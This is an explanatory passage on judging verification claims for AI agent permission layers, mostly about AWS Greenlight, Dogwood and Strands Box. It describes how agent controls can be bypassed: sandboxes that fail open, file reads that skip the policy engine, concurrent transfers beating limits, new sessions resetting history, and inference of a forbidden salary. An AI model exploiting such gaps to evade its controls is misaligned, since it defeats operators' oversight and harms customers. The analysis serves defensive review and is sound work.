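An exact rule can have effects that are not obvious from its plain-language version. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the example of a bank that wants to block any transfer that would bring the total for the past 12 hours above $50,000. AWS's software translates this into Dogwood, a policy language that extends Cedar with conditions on earlier calls. The translated rule adds up every transfer the agent has attempted, including refused ones. AWS calls this the safer reading, and it does keep the session's total within the limit. But if the agent requests $60,000 by mistake, the refused request still counts, and the rule blocks every transfer in that session for the next 12 hours. A proof that the total never exceeds $50,000 would not reveal this problem, so the reviewer should also ask for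 a check that ordinary transfers remain possible.

For the second question, the reviewer should ask how many checks ended without a result, and should not count those as passes. AWS explains that a sound reasoning tool may be unable to reach a verdict, but that customers can inspect a proof of every verdict it does reach.

A success rate from trials isn't an answer to the third question. If the agent obeyed a rule in 99.9% of trials, that result holds only for the language model and situations tested, and an attacker will look for situations like the 0.1% in which the agent failed.

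### Complete mediation

Every result about a permission layer assumes complete mediation, meaning that every path to the data passes through that layer. To check this, the reviewer should start from the data rather than the agent and list everyone and everything that can change a given record. The list may include a command line on the agent's machine, a scheduled job, an administrator's console and another team's agent, none of which appears among the agent's official tools.

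The best evidence that an agent can't bypass the permission layer is a data store that accepts only that layer's credentials, because an agent that reaches the store by another route has no valid key. Strands Box, AWS's open-source sandbox for agents, works this way for some services. The agent holds a placeholder instead of the real key, and a gateway inserts the real one as the request leaves the sandbox (Zorz, 2026, *Strands Box*).

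Strands Box also shows how a convenient setting can open a gap in policy enforcement. It sends the agent's shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints, which record events in one shared history. A rule can therefore block outgoing web requests after the agent has read a customer file. However, users can grant the agent direct access to chosen files. The operating system limits that access, but those reads bypass the policy engine. If the customer files are among the chosen files, the history has no record of the agent reading them, and the rule doesn't block the web request.

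Other systems skip the check when something goes wrong. GitLab, which runs coding agents in a sandbox, warns that if the sandbox cannot start, the agent runs without it, and the only sign is a warning in the log. Since version 19.6, administrators can make such jobs fail instead. Even then, GitLab does not guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own container image, because the setting only checks for a program with the right name.

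Some permission layers return a decision but don't enforce it. Amazon Verified Permissions answers each request with "allow" or "deny", and AWS says the customer's application is responsible for enforcing the answer. A proof about the rules doesn't cover any part of the application that acts without requesting a decision.

### Timing, facts and trusted code

"We check just before acting" is a poor answer to the fifth question even when it is true. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a rule that caps total transfers at $5,000 by adding up the completed ones. If three transfers of $2,000 arrive together, none has completed when the engine checks the others, so it allows all three. Changing one word in the rule, so that it adds up requests instead of responses, makes the engine refuse the third.

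A history-based rule also depends on where its history comes from. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the software that calls AWS's gateway chooses the session ID, and the rule counts only events in that session. A limit of three refunds an hour therefore applies to each session separately, and if an attacker can make the agent's software open new sessions, there is no overall limit. Administrators can also reset the count by accident, because AWS ends the active sessions when they add or change a history-based rule, and each new session starts with an empty history. An agent that had already transferred $45,000 under the bank's rule could then transfer another $50,000 within the same 12 hours.

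A good answer about the trusted base names specific parts. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer whom Zorz quotes, acknowledges that Strands Box requires users to trust more code than some alternatives, including complex interpreters and programs that intercept network protocols. He says bugs in that code "could mean bypassed policy". AWS has tested the code extensively, which reduces the risk but is weaker evidence than a proof.

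To answer the last question, an engineer can delete a forbid rule or separate a check from its action in the model, then confirm that the checker finds a counterexample. OpenClaw lists such deliberately broken models beside its checks, but states that the checks do not cover the full program. A tester can also try a forbidden call on the running system by every known path. GitLab describes a test job that prints evidence of what its sandbox blocks. Customers can run tests like these without relying on the supplier. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst quoted in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), recommends independent assurance when one company provides the infrastructure, the agent software and the security controls.

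### Applying the questions to AWS Greenlight

AWS presented Greenlight at re:Invent 2026, and the service was in preview that December. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, Greenlight denies access to all tools and network destinations by default. A language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning then searches for conflicting rules and for ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. After people approve the rules, Greenlight installs them in AWS's AgentCore Gateway or in Strands Box. Software outside the agent then checks each tool call and blocks any that would break a rule.

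Proving properties of a set of rules is separate from enforcing them. Any correctly built gate that checks every call will block what its rules forbid, whether or not the rules have been analyzed with automated reasoning. The analysis helps people find out, before deployment, what the rules allow in combination.

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, went further in a conference speech reported by ITWeb, saying that mathematical logic rules out any misinterpretation and that an agent has no way to break a specified rule. Shawn Bice, AWS's vice president of AI services, was more careful in an interview with Computertrends. He said that the proof covers only the policies and the system that the organisation has specified and modeled, and he called Greenlight one tool in a toolbox.

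The two statements agree if "a specified rule" means the formal version of the rule and the agent acts only through the gate. The promise about misinterpretation is harder to defend. AWS explains in its guide to writing Dogwood rules that validation can show a rule is well formed, but not that it expresses what its author meant. The guide covers a different tool, but Greenlight also starts from documents in ordinary language, so people still have to judge the translation into formal rules.

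Garman also argued from error rates. An agent that makes a mistake in 0.1% of steps has about a 35% chance (more precisely, almost 37%) of completing 1,000 steps without one. But a gate stops only the mistakes that break a rule. If an agent misreads a date and books a permitted flight for the wrong day, the booking passes the check. When the gate does refuse a wrong call, the agent still has to find the right one. So the "100 percent enforcement" that an AWS director describes in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) does not mean that agents complete 100% of their tasks correctly.

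Bice's own example, a rule that an airline's agent must never leave a passenger stranded, has the same problem. A gate could refuse to cancel a booking until the passenger has a replacement, but if the airline itself cancels the flight, no rule about tool calls can find the passenger a seat. According to AWS's guide, a policy engine permits or denies calls and cannot carry out an action that a rule demands.

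The table applies all nine questions, using AWS's documentation and the reports on the launch.

| Question | What is public | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Property | The customer's approved rules, and searches for conflicts and unapproved access | The exact formulas behind those searches |
| 2. Model and bounds | Coverage of all combinations of actions within a specified model | What the model contains, and whether it limits the length of a sequence |
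| 3. Agent | The agent cannot change the rules | Whether the analysis lets the agent choose any arguments in any order |
| 4. Paths | The gateway and the sandbox check the calls that pass through them | Paths that a customer leaves outside them |
| 5. Atomicity | The gate blocks forbidden calls before they run | Whether a permission can change between the check and the tool's effect |
| 6. Facts | Rules can use signed login details, tool arguments and session history | Which of these each customer's rules depend on |
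| 7. Code | Cedar's developers test its engine against a formal model | Whether Dogwood's engine and Greenlight's translation have similar evidence |
| 8. Trusted base | Interpreters and interceptors in Strands Box | A complete list for Greenlight and the gateway |
| 9. Broken version | Examples of faulty Cedar rules that AWS's analysis catches | A similar set for Greenlight |

The second row comes from UA.News' *Amazon’s AWS cloud division launches Greenlight service to control AI agents*, which relays Bice's description. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* limits the claim in the fourth row to agent traffic that goes through its gateways. History-based rules cover less, because they do not control requests between a gateway and the agents it calls in another AWS account or region.

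The largest open question about the proof is whether it covers rules that depend on earlier calls. When AWS released Dogwood in August 2026, InfoQ reported that Cedar's analysis tools could not handle such rules. Greenlight came later, and Bice describes it as checking combinations of tool calls. This suggests that AWS may have found a way to analyse some of these rules, but the public descriptions don't confirm it. A customer could test this by writing two history-based rules that contradict each other, such as one that requires approval before any refund and one that forbids refunds after approval, and seeing whether Greenlight reports the conflict.

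Concurrent agents are another gap. Help Net Security lists support for multi-agent systems as a future addition. According to AWS's guide, its engine cannot enforce rules such as a daily limit across all of a customer's concurrent sessions, so two agents in separate sessions could each transfer $50,000 under the bank's rule, for a total of $100,000. The descriptions also don't mention locks or version checks on the data, so Greenlight should not be assumed to prevent lost updates or actions based on outdated records. InfoQ reports that AWS plans to let Dogwood express handoffs and locks between agents.

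The public evidence that a system has been verified is fairly good for one agent whose calls all go through the gateway and which is governed by Cedar rules that depend only on the current call. The evidence is much weaker for limits that depend on history, and it doesn't yet support a claim about several agents sharing an account.

### What verification of these layers leaves out

Even a system with good answers to all nine questions can cause harm through permitted actions. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) notes that a tool call may be safe alone but harmful after an earlier one. For example, an agent with permission to read customer records and send email could email the records to a stranger. A history-based rule can forbid this sequence once someone has thought of it, and narrower permissions help with sequences that nobody has thought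 of. Observer reports Garman's recommendation that an agent have at most the permissions of the employee it works for, and often fewer. Monitoring for unusual activity can catch some of the harmful actions that these measures miss, such as 300 small refunds that no customer requested.

An agent can also work out forbidden information from permitted data. Suppose it is allowed to see average salaries but not individual ones. It asks for the average salary of a ten-person team and gets $60,000, then asks for the average of nine of those people and gets $58,000. The tenth person therefore earns 10 × $60,000 − 9 × $58,000 = $78,000. Both requests comply with the rules, and a rule against groups smaller than five would not block either one. Differential privacy, one of the requirements that compare several runs, addresses this by adding random noise to the answers and limiting how much they reveal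 together.

The policy itself may be wrong or incomplete. One of AWS's sample rules limits refunds to 2,500 in whatever unit the refund tool uses. If an engineer expects cents and writes 250,000, but the tool counts dollars, the limit becomes $250,000, and every proof about the rule still succeeds. Automated analysis finds some mistakes. In an AWS example, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers, so together they block every refund for gold customers. The analysis detects the conflict, but a person has to decide which rule is wrong. To catch mistakes that don't create a conflict, the policy's owner can list calls that the rules must allow or refuse, ideally before seeing the formal version, because a faulty translation can mislead the owner too.

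Outside systems can react in ways the formal model omits. An agent might have permission to cancel one night of a hotel stay and do so, and the hotel's software might respond by cancelling the whole reservation. The engineer can add this reaction to the model once it is known. Until then, the company can test the agent against a trial version of the hotel's service and compare its booking records with the hotel's every day. For payments, a spending limit at the bank works even if the company's model of the payment service is wrong.

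None of these checks measures the quality of the agent's work. An agent can book a permitted flight on the right date with a nine-hour layover even when a direct flight costs less. According to AWS's guide, a policy engine cannot enforce a requirement to act in the customer's best financial interest, because the requirement sets no condition on any particular action. AWS assigns this requirement to the agent's instructions, training and evaluations. Companies can also have people review a sample of completed tasks.

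### The case for a narrow guarantee

Defenders of these methods accept most of these limits. AWS argues that engineers should treat the language model as untrusted and check its tool calls, which are its only way to affect the outside world. It sees serious drawbacks in the alternatives, because fixing every step in advance removes most of the benefit of using an agent, and people who must approve every action grow tired and stop paying attention.

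A guarantee of this kind limits the worst case, which an average test result cannot do. One of Brooker's examples is a limit of $100 a day on a payments service. If the limit works as intended, even an attacker who controls everything the language model writes cannot spend more than that through the service. Unlike a test result, the limit still applies when the language model is changed.

This is a good argument when a rule can describe the loss and the company keeps its other safeguards. Keeping them may be difficult. Bice hopes that verified limits will let people supervise agents instead of approving each step, but some of those people would have noticed a foolish action that the rules permit if they were still approving each step.

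A reviewer can often accept a narrower claim than the one made. If the gateway enforces the payment limit separately for each session, "the agent cannot spend more than $100 a day" has to become "no session can spend more than $100 in 24 hours through this gateway". The narrower claim remains true if the agent opens a second session, and it shows that the company also needs a limit at the bank.
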